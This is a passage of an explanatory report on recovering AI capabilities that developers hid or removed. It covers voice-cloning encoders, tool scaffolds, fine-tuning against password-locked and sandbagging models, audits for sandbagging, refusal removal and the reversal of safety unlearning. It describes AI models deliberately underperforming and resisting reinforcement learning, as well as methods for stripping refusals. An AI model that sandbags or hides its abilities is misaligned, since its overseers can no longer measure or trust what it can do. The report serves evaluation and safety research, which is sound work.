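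An article in *Towards Data Science*, which daily.dev summarises, describes an attempt to work around the missing encoder without rebuilding it. Its author had a computer search for numbers that the public decoder would turn into something close to a target recording. The decoder tolerated small errors in the numbers, so an approximate answer was usable. The search took about an hour on an Apple computer for eight seconds of speech, and the summary calls the result "approximate voice cloning". The summary includes no quality scores, so this is weak evidence that the full capability was recovered.

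The hour spent on eight seconds of audio is mostly needed only once per voice, because someone who has the numbers for a voice can reuse them to generate any amount of speech. The delay would hardly matter to a fraudster who wanted to imitate one person, though it would frustrate a business that wanted to clone thousands of customers' voices.

Another outsider, rishikksh20, has written software, *Voxtral Codec PyTorch*, to train a system like Voxtral's encoder and decoder from scratch. The project has no finished release and does not claim to reproduce Mistral's version in full. Even a well-trained copy would describe voices in a code that the public Voxtral model had never learned, because the numbers in such a system are like an arbitrary code, and a system trained separately would develop a different one.

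| Model | Developer's reason | What outsiders supplied | Evidence of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaTTS 3 | Security | A working encoder, used in a public demonstration | An informal remark that it works well for some uses |
| Kyutai TTS | Consent and preventing abuse | A small encoder trained on the published voices | No test of similarity |
| Voxtral TTS | None given | A slow search for suitable numbers, and unfinished code for a new encoder | A description of the cloning as approximate |

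Outsiders found at least a partial way around the omission in each case, but none of them measured how much cloning quality they recovered. The earlier study of a different synthesiser concluded that withholding the encoder only made cloning less convenient. This suggests that careful work can recover a lot of the quality, but it doesn't show how much was recovered for these three models.

These attempts were also less complete than Anole's repair. Chameleon's public weights still contained nearly everything needed to generate images, and the team could check its work by looking at the pictures. An encoder has to learn the separate skill of extracting a voice from a recording, though many people have built encoders for other speech models.

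People who want to copy a voice can often use another model instead. In Kyutai's English comparison, Chatterbox scored 70.3 for similarity and CSM scored 82.5, and anyone can download versions of both. Kyutai later changed course. According to its *Text-to-speech* page, Pocket TTS, released in January 2026, can clone the voice from any audio sample when run locally. Kyutai put the cloning weights behind an access gate, but its licence allowed others to redistribute them, and OpenEnsemble's *pocket-tts* is an ungated copy of the English weights.

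### What tools and scaffolds add

A developer might sell API access to a language model without tools such as web search or a place to run code. Outsiders can usually replace these much more easily than a speech encoder, because a language model uses its tools through text.

The scaffold lists the available tools in the prompt and explains how to request them. To use a tool, the model writes a request in the specified format. The scaffold reads the request, runs the search or program, and adds the result to the next prompt. This repeats until the task is finished. Only the model itself has to run on the developer's servers.

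If a developer disables its own search tool, users can still connect another one. To prevent this, the developer would have to stop the model from writing tool requests, or detect and block them. Either would be hard to do reliably, because a user can choose any format for the requests, including plain English. The replacement may work less smoothly than the original, because a model trained to use tools generally makes better requests than one that only follows instructions in the prompt.

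Connecting a scaffold does not remove filters on the API. Every prompt, tool result and answer still passes through the developer's servers. Fable's safeguards stopped almost all attempts on ExploitBench even though the model was using a scaffold.

Search gives a model information that it never learned or doesn't remember accurately. For instance, Anthropic gives May 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Claude Opus 5, so the model needs search or a supplied document to answer questions about events in July 2026. Running code gives the model exact results for calculations and lets it test the programs it writes and correct its mistakes.

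Memory matters most on long tasks, which may produce far more text than a model can take in at once. A scaffold can save the model's notes and put the relevant ones back into the prompt later. If the notes are useful, the model can continue without starting again.

Repeated attempts give the model no new information, but they can raise its score considerably. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

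1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 20% of the time has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The user needs to be able to recognise the successful attempt to benefit, because choosing one of the ten answers at random would leave the success rate at 20%. Recognising it is easy when the task is to write a program that can be tested, and much harder when the task is to propose a scientific theory.

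The formula also assumes that the model has a real chance of solving every task. If it scores 20% because it always solves one fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, ten attempts at each task would use ten times the compute and give the same score as one.

### How large the gains are

In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues tried to put such gains on a common scale. They reviewed tool use, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and training on generated data. For each technique, they estimated how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to achieve the same improvement. If a model with a new scaffold performs as well as one trained with five times the computing power, the scaffold has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5.

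Most of the techniques had gains of more than 5, and some had gains of more than 20. Any fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so an outsider could get a sizeable improvement for a small fraction of what the developer had spent.

These estimates are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues based them on published results from older models rather than new experiments. Some of the techniques also required access to the weights, which API users don't have. Developers have since trained their models to reason step by step and use tools, so the models already have part of what a scaffold used to add. A gain of 5 also doesn't mean a model becomes five times as good at anything.

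More recent comparisons test the same model with and without tools. OpenAI reported such results for o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest for school students, o4-mini scored 92.7% without tools and 99.5% when it could run Python code. o3 improved from 88.9% to 98.4%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields, Python and web browsing raised o3's score only from about 20% to about 25%.

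How much a tool helps depends heavily on whether it provides what the model lacks. The answer to every AIME math problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, and a short program can often find or check it. But many expert questions require understanding that neither a calculator nor a search engine supplies.

If OpenAI had sold o4-mini without Python, outsiders could probably have closed nearly all of the gap on the AIME. Python is free, and an outsider's copy runs the same code as OpenAI's. The speech models are a very different case because the missing part was unique to each product.

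Repeated attempts moderately improved one model's results on software repairs. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model solved 77.2% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software projects, with one attempt at each. The score rose to 82.0% when a scaffold ran several attempts in parallel and selected the best. Outsiders might have gained less from the same number of attempts, because Anthropic made the selection partly with an internal scoring model that they didn't have.

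### Telling a model to keep trying

A model may also fail because it gives up too early. Anthropic tested this with Opus 5 on ExploitBench, which suits the purpose because it gives credit for partial progress.

Lee and Brumley (2026) designed *ExploitBench* because others counted a crash as a successful exploit. Crashing a program is only an early stage of an attack, and turning the crash into control over the target is harder. *ExploitBench* divides the process into 16 capability flags, from running the faulty code to taking full control. A model's score is the average number of flags it reaches.

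Anthropic had earlier run a range of Claude models on the benchmark's 41 known vulnerabilities, with three trials each, and Lee and Brumley verified the results. Every model could at least reach or trigger the vulnerabilities. Only models from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards made progress on the next stage, building the means of an attack inside V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Escaping from V8's protective sandbox was another large jump in difficulty. A pass-or-fail score would have hidden these differences.

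Opus 5 averaged 9.62 out of a maximum of 16 flags in a plain run. Anthropic found that the average rose to 10.14 with a prompt to keep trying. The increase of 0.52 is about 5% of the original score and about 8% of the gap between that score and the maximum.

Opus 5 therefore probably stopped too soon in the plain run to show all of its ability. But the instruction had only a small effect, and part of that could be due to chance. If stopping early had been the main obstacle, the instruction should have made a much larger difference. Most of the remaining gap must have other causes, such as a lack of skill or a limit on how long the model could work.

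The average doesn't show how the improvement was spread across runs. In 100 runs, an increase of 0.52 is 52 additional flags, which could come from 52 runs that each reached one more flag or from about nine runs that each reached six more. The second pattern would be more worrying, because a few of those runs might have progressed from a crash to a working attack. Anyone using the result to judge danger would want to know how many runs reached the highest flags under each prompt.

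### Separating the model's skill from the tool's

The instruction to keep trying contains no knowledge about browsers or how to attack them, so whatever Opus 5 gained from it must have come from skill the model already had. Similarly, the four faces that brought back Chameleon's ability to draw camels added too little to have supplied that skill.

A model with search can find the answer to a test question on a website and copy it. The score then reflects the website's contents and the model's ability to look things up. Greenblatt and colleagues ruled out putting a French dictionary in the prompt for the same reason. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 includes blocklists for Humanity's Last Exam and for BrowseComp, a test of web research. Blocking sites that might reveal the answers makes the score more informative and still lets the model use search for ordinary research.

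Most tools fall somewhere between these extremes. When o4-mini solves a contest problem with Python, the interpreter does the arithmetic, but the model has to turn the problem into a program and recognise when the output makes sense. In voice cloning, the encoder describes how one person sounds, and the released model uses that description to say new sentences in the person's voice, an ability it learned from a huge number of other recordings.

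A tester can better separate a tool's contribution from the model's by giving the same tool to a weaker model. Suppose a scaffold raises a strong model's score from 40% to 70%. If it also raises a weak model's score from 10% to 68%, most of the performance probably comes from the scaffold. If the weak model only reaches 12%, the scaffold depends on abilities that the weak model lacks and the strong one has. Anthropic made this kind of comparison when it checked Amazon's exploit demonstration on the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

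The scaffold's instructions need checking too, because they can contain a lot of expertise. A security specialist might write instructions that divide an attack into stages and list what the model should look for at each. A high score would then partly measure the specialist's knowledge. If the scaffold only offers a command line and a place for notes, the model has to work out the stages itself, so the same score would be much stronger evidence of its own skill.

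## Can fine-tuning recover a skill that training has hidden?

A scaffold helps a model make better use of skills it already shows, but it may not help much if training has taught the model to decline a task or do it badly. Someone who can fine-tune the model can directly train it to do the task properly. In experiments with deliberately hidden skills, a single good example has often been enough to recover the skill. Fine-tuning is much less reliable when the outsider has no good examples and no way to score the model's attempts.

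### How training hides a skill

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to refuse questions about making explosives, using examples of such questions paired with polite refusals. This makes refusals more likely, but it does not reward the model for losing its knowledge of chemistry, which it needs to answer many harmless questions. A small change in when the model uses that knowledge would fit the examples as well as erasing it. Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier research that found fine-tuning makes mostly superficial changes that are easy to undo.

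Training can also make a model attempt a task but give poor answers, which is harder to recognise than a refusal because it looks like inability. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), researchers made three open-weight models underperform in four ways, including prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every model kept its accuracy when the prompt contained the right text, so the skill was still there.

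### The password-locking recipe

Greenblatt and colleagues hide a skill by training one model to imitate two others. On an ordinary prompt x, it learns to give a weak model's answer. When a password surrounds the prompt, it learns to give a strong model's answer:

training data = {(x, weak(x))} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong(x))}

Each pair consists of a prompt and the answer the model should learn to give. The password was a harmless-looking sentence. In 80% of the examples with weak answers, the researchers inserted a wrong password so the model would respond only to the right one.

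On most tasks, the researchers first trained a version of the same model to do the task well, then took the strong answers from it. This ensured the locked model could produce such answers. The weak model had learned to imitate the strong one as best it could, so its answers were real attempts at the task.

| Task | Model with the hidden skill | Weak model | Problems | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
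| Writing code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | 3,837 | Often one |
| Mathematics | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | 12,500 | Often one |
| Explaining the mistake in a piece of code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | 3,726 | Few, but recovery stayed incomplete |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | 15,439 | A few hundred |

For each task, the researchers used 10% of the problems to train the weak model, 40% to lock the strong one, 30% to try to recover the skill and 20% for the final test. In mathematics, that meant 1,250, 5,000, 3,750 and 2,500 problems respectively. The recovery attempts used none of the problems from the locking stage and never used the password.

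### One demonstration or several hundred

On tasks with long answers, training repeatedly on a single demonstration (a problem together with a good answer) was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Using 512 demonstrations was not much better than using four.

Recovering the skill on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that long answers are more informative and harder to memorise. The correct letter out of four carries at most two bits of information, while a complete program gives the model an example of good work at every step.

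Training can also hide a skill without a password. In one variation, the researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems well in English but badly in Spanish with a different notation. Fine-tuning on a few correct Spanish solutions recovered the skill as easily as in the password-locked models.

A more serious worry is that these locks might be unusually easy to remove because the researchers added them to finished models. To test this, they trained tiny models, with 18 million weights, that had a lock from the beginning. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, but the total was still small. The experiment used artificial puzzles, so it is only modest evidence about large language models.

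The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models fine-tuned on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their own performance with the password. Adding more of these answers did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens some real safety tests. For example, Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, which might have left part of its ability hidden.

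Recovery on the code critiques fell short for a related reason. The strong model had learned to write critiques through reinforcement learning, and its critiques had become better than the reference critiques used as demonstrations. When the researchers trained the locked model on the strong model's critiques instead, it recovered almost completely. An outsider would not normally have these critiques, because producing them requires the skill that the developer has hidden.

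### Skills locked with other passwords

An outsider may have good demonstrations for only some of the skills that a developer has hidden. To test whether training on those demonstrations would also recover the other skills, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models on 512 demonstrations from one domain, such as one group of exam subjects, and measured performance on the other domains. Performance there usually rose about as much as when the demonstrations covered every domain.

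This worked even when each domain had its own password. Demonstrations in mathematics also helped unlock code, and the reverse. The researchers suggest that answering correctly in general may be easier for the model than answering correctly only in biology, for example. A few demonstrations would then be enough to switch it back to answering correctly everywhere.

The results varied more between exam subjects, and using separate passwords weakened the locks. Models with several passwords already performed somewhat better without a password, and somewhat worse with one, than models with a single password. Part of the transfer may therefore have occurred because the locks were hard to keep separate.

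### Learning from scores alone

An outsider who has no good demonstrations can use reinforcement learning instead if they can tell right answers from wrong ones, for example by running a program to see whether it works. Greenblatt and colleagues used one such method, called expert iteration. In each round, the locked model answers 640 problems, the researchers select the 64 best answers, and the model trains on those before starting the next round. Fifty rounds require 32,000 scored answers, whereas training on demonstrations often required only one demonstration.

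Expert iteration recovered most of the hidden skill in writing code and critiques, as did repeatedly training the model on comparisons between pairs of its own answers. Both methods did worse in mathematics. There the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is very bad at the subject, so it produced too few correct solutions for the training to reinforce. Recovery was better when the weak model being imitated was better at solving problems.

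A few mediocre demonstrations can help here. Models that trained on some before starting reinforcement learning often reached high scores in fewer steps.

### Harder locks and larger models

Password-locked models may be too easy a test, because the locking directly trains only what the model writes. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues created a harder test by applying circuit breaking to password-locked models. This trains the model's internal activations, as well as its words, to differ when the password is missing.

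*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* reports a comparison of prompting, fine-tuning and adding steering vectors to the model's activations. Prompting and fine-tuning could bring back hidden skills, but steering failed. When the hidden skill was writing code, only fine-tuning worked.

The researchers who developed reference-grafting think steering failed because it did not push the activations far enough. They compared activations with and without the password to find the direction, v, in which the two differed most on average. For each set of activations h, they then replaced its position along that direction with the unlocked model's position, t:

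new h = h − (h · v)v + tv

The first subtraction removes the current position, and the last term adds the new one. In a small Qwen model, the locked position was −28 and the unlocked position was +68. Accuracy stayed low until the researchers had moved the activations about 60% of the way to the unlocked position, then rose steeply and levelled off.

Grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions in eleven password-locked models with up to 32 billion weights. Fine-tuning did about equally well on all of them. Among the models Hofstätter's team released, grafting recovered 94% and 99% in two versions of Mistral-7B but only 44% in Gemma-2-9B. Grafting failed on circuit-broken models, which disrupted the corrected activations again in later layers. An outsider would also need an example of the unlocked state to copy. The researchers mostly used the password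 to get one, though they say a few honest answers could work instead.

In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) got much less encouraging results from fine-tuning. They tested both of Hofstätter's model types, using base and assistant versions of Mistral models. The table shows accuracy in percent.

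| Method | Password-locked base | Password-locked assistant | Circuit-broken base | Circuit-broken assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the answer for the model | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small added set of weights | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

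On the password-locked models, simple prompts worked far better than fine-tuning. Guessing would score about 25% on the four-option questions, so the assistant version was still mostly avoiding correct answers after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning probably did poorly because the researchers used only four demonstrations in their main experiments, while Greenblatt's team had needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions.

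The last row of the table shows the team's own method, which trains small corrections to only certain attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. The team chose heads whose activity became less connected to that of related heads during sandbagging.

The main experiments used larger models that were instructed to underperform, with no lock in the weights. Under these instructions, Llama-3.3-70B scored 16.5% on MMLU. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights on four demonstrations raised its average score over five runs to 74.5%, with a standard deviation of 11.6 percentage points. On a school science test, the average was 80.4% and the standard deviation 24.6 points. A tester who trained the model only once could easily have had an unlucky run and concluded that the model lacked the skill. Adjusting selected attention heads gave slightly higher averages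 and much less variation, with standard deviations of 1.6 and 3.8 points.

### An audit with false alarms

Testers in these experiments knew that each model was hiding something, but an auditor usually doesn't know whether a model is. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with partners, the team looking for sandbagging models (the blue team) didn't know either.

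Two of the five models were sandbagging. The opposing red team had trained both to imitate Llama-3.1-8B, although they were built on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. Cedar underperformed on a wide range of tasks, and Oak only on hacking challenges. Two of the other three models had odd habits meant to attract suspicion, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages in the middle of their reasoning. The third was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, padded to look like a larger model.

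In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations, but classified only one model correctly. It suspected all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar, which was not one of them, should be deployed.

The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on a few demonstrations. Cedar's scores rose sharply after training on one demonstration, and the team raised its estimated probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking challenge. When the researchers did this training after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

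The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* covers ten detection methods from the game and the follow-up work. Training on one demonstration was the most effective method the blue team tried, but it caused false alarms because honest models sometimes improved too. One honest model gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, and the blue team still suspected it.

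Some of the gains clearly did not come from hidden skill. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe after seeing one game, because their computer opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the moves. Oak also improved by more than its lock could explain, since entering the password raised its score by only 13 points. A gain of 35 points would be a recovered fraction of about 2.7. Testers need separate controls to tell how much of such a gain is new learning.

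The game also showed that unlocking one skill doesn't always unlock others. Training Cedar on a science question raised its score on hacking challenges by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking. The transfer that Greenblatt's team found may therefore depend on how broadly a model underperforms. If a developer has hidden one narrow skill, a tester may have to suspect that the skill is hidden and train on exactly that skill to recover it.

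### Refusal and inability

The blue team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but test scores did not improve and mostly got worse. Cedar and Oak were already attempting their tasks, so there were no refusals on those tasks to remove.

When a model does refuse, it helps to split its score into two parts:

score = share of tasks attempted × success rate on attempted tasks

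Suppose a model refuses 90% of the questions on a test and answers 60% of the rest correctly, for a score of 6%. If an outsider removes the refusals, and the refused questions are no harder than the others, the score rises to 60%. The model has learned nothing new, because the refusals had only hidden its skill.

Because people routinely remove refusals from open-weight models, OpenAI tested what a determined outsider could do with its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to play the part of an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

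The researchers first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it still performed as well on a general science test. They then tried to make it better at biology and cybersecurity.

In biology, the released model scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After the training, it beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The overall improvement in biology came partly from removing refusals and partly from greater skill, including better use of a web browser. The model remained below expert level at finding errors in laboratory procedures, where refusals were not the main obstacle, even after training aimed at that task.

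The cybersecurity results were very different, because gpt-oss had never refused those tests. The researchers trained it on 264 hacking challenges. Its score on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, possibly by chance, and it could not break into any of the simulated networks without hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches too soon. Other methods, including fine-tuning on successful solutions, added at most four percentage points.

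The fine-tuned model remained below OpenAI's o3 overall, and the company had judged o3 below its threshold for high risk in both fields. This contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but it also had better training methods than almost any outsider. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more varied data or better scaffolds might have achieved more. Still, the low cybersecurity scores are much stronger evidence of inability than the same scores would have been before fine-tuning. They apply to a 2025 model and are weak evidence of what current open-weight models could do.

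### Skills lost by accident

Training can also weaken skills that nobody meant to restrict. A model fine-tuned for one narrow job often gets worse at others. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, although some of the "forgotten" skill may still be in the weights.

In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to restore such skills in specialised versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their method leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and adds a side network, about 0.13% of the model's size, that corrects the model's output. A gate turns the correction on for general questions and off for the specialised task. To repair a new model, a second network compares the new model's activations on 150 general prompts with the base model's, then generates a side network for it. The new model needs no further training.

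In the main test, the repaired models reached 93.4% of the base models' average score on 15 general benchmarks and kept 99.5% of their specialised performance. The first figure makes the recovery look more complete than it was, because the specialised models had still scored more than 80% as high as the base models before the repair. Averaging the published scores gives 60.2 for the base models, 49.6 for the specialised ones and 56.2 after repair:

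recovered fraction = (56.2 − 49.6) / (60.2 − 49.6) ≈ 0.62

Some individual losses were large. After Qwen was trained to sort requests to a voice assistant into seven categories, its score on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, fell from 56.1% to 1.8%. The repair raised the score to 36.0%, recovering about 63% of the loss. A model trained to produce category names may stop writing programs without losing the ability to do so.

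But HyperRepair probably also teaches the models something new, because its side networks learn from general questions with correct answers. A version of Qwen specialised in reading comprehension had lost almost no general ability, averaging 63.1 against the base model's 63.3, yet the repair raised its average to 66.7. Most of that gain must have been new learning or better elicitation, and the recovered fraction of about 21 is meaningless as a measure of recovery. The overall figure of 0.62 could therefore also include some new learning.

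### When fine-tuning fails

Good demonstrations are hardest to find for the most advanced skills. People can't demonstrate how to solve a research problem that no one has solved, and training on a weaker model's attempt may limit the stronger model's performance. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* raises another problem for models that reason at length before answering. Training such a model on another model's reasoning could disrupt its own way of reasoning, so its scores might fall for reasons unrelated to hidden skill.

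Reinforcement learning doesn't require demonstrations, but it works only if the tester can score the answers reliably. In one experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the locked model's programs instead of checking whether they worked. The locked model improved faster at first, but its performance later declined because the programs with the highest ratings were not always correct. Open-ended research is even harder to score, since even experts may disagree about which of two ideas is better.

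Even a perfect method of scoring answers helps little if the model almost never succeeds. If the model gets one answer in 10,000 right, a round of 640 attempts has about a 6% chance of containing a correct answer. Across 50 rounds, the tester could expect only about three correct answers to train the model on.

A model might even keep its successes rare throughout training. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, studied this by training versions of Qwen3-14B, a model with about 14 billion weights, to underperform during reinforcement learning. In the method they used to try to recover the skill, the model answers the same question several times, and training compares each answer's reward with the average for the group:

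advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from those answers.

The researchers tried two ways of making a model underperform on multiple-choice biology questions. One version aimed for any wrong answer, and reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 25% to more than 50%. Reinforcement learning did not improve the accuracy of the other version, which chose answers by a fixed rule unrelated to the question. This version followed its rule only 80% of the time, while the first followed its strategy 95% of the time, so variety in the wrong answers seems to have mattered more than how often the model gave them.

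They also locked the model's coding skill so that it passed about 20% of tests when a certain line appeared in the task and about 65% otherwise. Reinforcement learning could not recover the skill from a strongly locked version, but fine-tuning on good solutions from Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, restored it fully in about 100 training steps. Solutions from a weak model can therefore be useful if someone filters out the mistakes, which Greenblatt's team had not done with the answers from Llama-7B.

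In these studies, researchers trained or instructed models to underperform, and usually knew where to find correct answers. Jang and colleagues warn that testers may not have full examples of correct behaviour for the dangerous skills they most want to measure. They suggest training on easier tasks or on examples from weaker trusted models, but Oak's results show that training on one task can leave another completely locked.

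## Do unlearning and leaving out training data prevent recovery?

Fine-tuning can recover a hidden skill because the skill is still in the model's weights. Unlearning and data filtering aim to leave no skill there to recover. Unlearning damages knowledge that a trained model already has, while filtering keeps the relevant material out of the pre-training data.

Whether a developer used unlearning or left out the training data makes a large difference to an outsider who has the weights. Unlearning may only have cut off access to the knowledge, whereas a model trained on filtered data has to learn the subject for the first time, and the outsider has to find the material to teach it. In published experiments, researchers reversed most unlearning within a few dozen training steps, while filtered models resisted recovery for thousands of steps.

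### An unlearning method step by step

Most of these experiments use the same test, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The questions test expert knowledge close to what someone would need to build a weapon, but exclude the most sensitive information. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

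Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method called CUT. It needs a forget set, which is text on the hazardous subject, and a retain set of ordinary text, for which they used Wikipedia articles. Training then changes the model's activations in one layer:

1. Give the original model two short prompts, one describing it as a novice at a hazardous topic and one describing it as an expert. Subtract the expert activations from the novice ones. The result, h, is a direction that roughly represents not knowing the topic.
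2. Give the model text from the forget set, x_f, and measure how far its activations are from where they would be if someone had pushed them along h.
3. Give it text from the retain set, x_r, and measure how far its activations have drifted from the original model's.
4. Adjust the weights to make both distances small.

Written as losses, which are numbers that training tries to reduce, this is:

forget loss = ‖M(x_f) − (M₀(x_f) + c·h)‖²

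retain loss = ‖M(x_r) − M₀(x_r)‖²

total loss = forget loss + α · retain loss

M stands for the activations of the model being trained, and M₀ for those of an unchanged copy. The number c sets how hard to push, and α sets how much to prioritize preserving everything else.

Later studies mostly tested a variant called RMU. According to *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), RMU pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random vector instead of towards a novice's activations. The later layers then receive something close to noise when the hazardous subject comes up.

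CUT worked well on the test it was built for. The biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, and its cybersecurity score fell from 42.9% to 24.9%. Its score on MMLU, the broad set of exam questions, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But scores on introductory virology and computer security also dropped sharply, although CUT was meant to keep this related knowledge.

Li and colleagues then looked for leftover knowledge by training a simple detector to read the right answers from the unlearned model's activations. It did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for jailbreaks on a larger model, Yi-34B. The search got answers from the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. The search covered only two questions and changed only the prompt.

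That test was reasonable for the use they had in mind, a model behind an API. They suggested that a developer could serve the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved researchers and security professionals. Anthropic now divides access between Fable and Mythos similarly, but it uses filters rather than unlearning.

### Unlearned models after fine-tuning

Unlearning does much worse when the attacker can change the weights. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had scored 70% on the biology questions. They saved several versions from each method, 65 models in total, and tried 11 attacks on them. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six changed the weights or activations.

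The table shows the version of each method that best combined forgetting with general ability. Scores are in percent. The recovered fraction is for the best attack on the weights or activations, with 70% as the full score.

| Method | What it trains the model to do | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best attack on weights or activations | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Make more errors on hazardous text and fewer on other text | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.93 |
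| RMU | Send activations on hazardous text in a random direction | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.70 |
| RMU + LAT | The same, while someone disturbs the activations | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | Make activations on hazardous text look like noise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.88 |
| ELM | Imitate someone who lacks the knowledge | 24 | 38 | 71 | 1.02 |
| Circuit breaking | Turn activations at right angles to the originals | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.91 |
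| TAR | Withstand simulated fine-tuning attacks | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.19 |
| PB&J | Alter activations that matter mainly for hazardous text | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.85 |

Prompts recovered little, and they didn't raise the score above 39% for any unlearning method. Fine-tuning was far more effective. It recovered about 70% or more of what seven of the eight methods had removed, and everything that ELM had removed. Unlearning may therefore be a useful safeguard for a model behind an API but a poor one for a model that anyone can download.

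Che and colleagues say they fine-tuned for at most 16 training steps, although their list of settings includes runs of up to 50. Both are very small amounts of fine-tuning. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

That single step used only 64 short passages of harmless biology. These could hardly have taught the model the answers to hundreds of specialised questions, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Deeb and Roger checked this more directly by retraining unlearned models on some facts and testing them on others. The detector's failure in the earlier study was weak evidence of removal, because knowledge can be hard to read from a model's activations and still be easy to restore.

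Part of each increase may come from test-taking tricks rather than knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. Unlearning might suppress such tricks, and fine-tuning might bring them back. This could account for a rise from 25% to the mid-40s, but not for scores of 57% to 71%.

A good score immediately after unlearning also did little to predict how well a method would withstand attacks. Circuit breaking had the study's best overall result before the attacks, removing nearly all of the measured knowledge with little damage to other skills, but its recovered fraction was still 0.91. Researchers still compare new methods on scores taken before any attack. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, presents a method that leaves a model showing less biology and cybersecurity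 knowledge than RMU does, and slightly more general knowledge. This is an improvement for models offered through an API, but for open-weight models the score after fine-tuning matters more.

### Recovery without genuine examples

The attackers in that study had real biology texts to train on. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked what someone could recover without genuine examples. They taught six small language models pairs of names and email addresses from the public archive of emails from the energy company Enron. They then trained the models on unrelated text, which made them worse at recalling the addresses.

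The team fine-tuned each model on addresses the model had produced itself, without checking whether they were right. This raised recall of 100 target addresses by 6 to 21 percentage points. One version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, went from 42 correct addresses to 63. Recall also rose, to about 57 correct addresses, when the fine-tuning used only the names of people the model had not memorised.

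A control experiment makes it unlikely that this was ordinary learning. The team applied the same fine-tuning changes to a matching model that had never seen the 100 targets. It got 13 right both before and after, and those 13 were presumably work addresses that are easy to guess from a name. The original model's gain therefore depended on what it had learned earlier.

Explicit unlearning almost eliminated the effect. After moderate unlearning with a method called NPO, the recovery attempt raised recall only from 71.0% to 71.3%, and after stronger unlearning recall stayed at 32.0%. Recovery was also weak when the team replaced the addresses with random strings, which follow no pattern that the model could learn from its own guesses.

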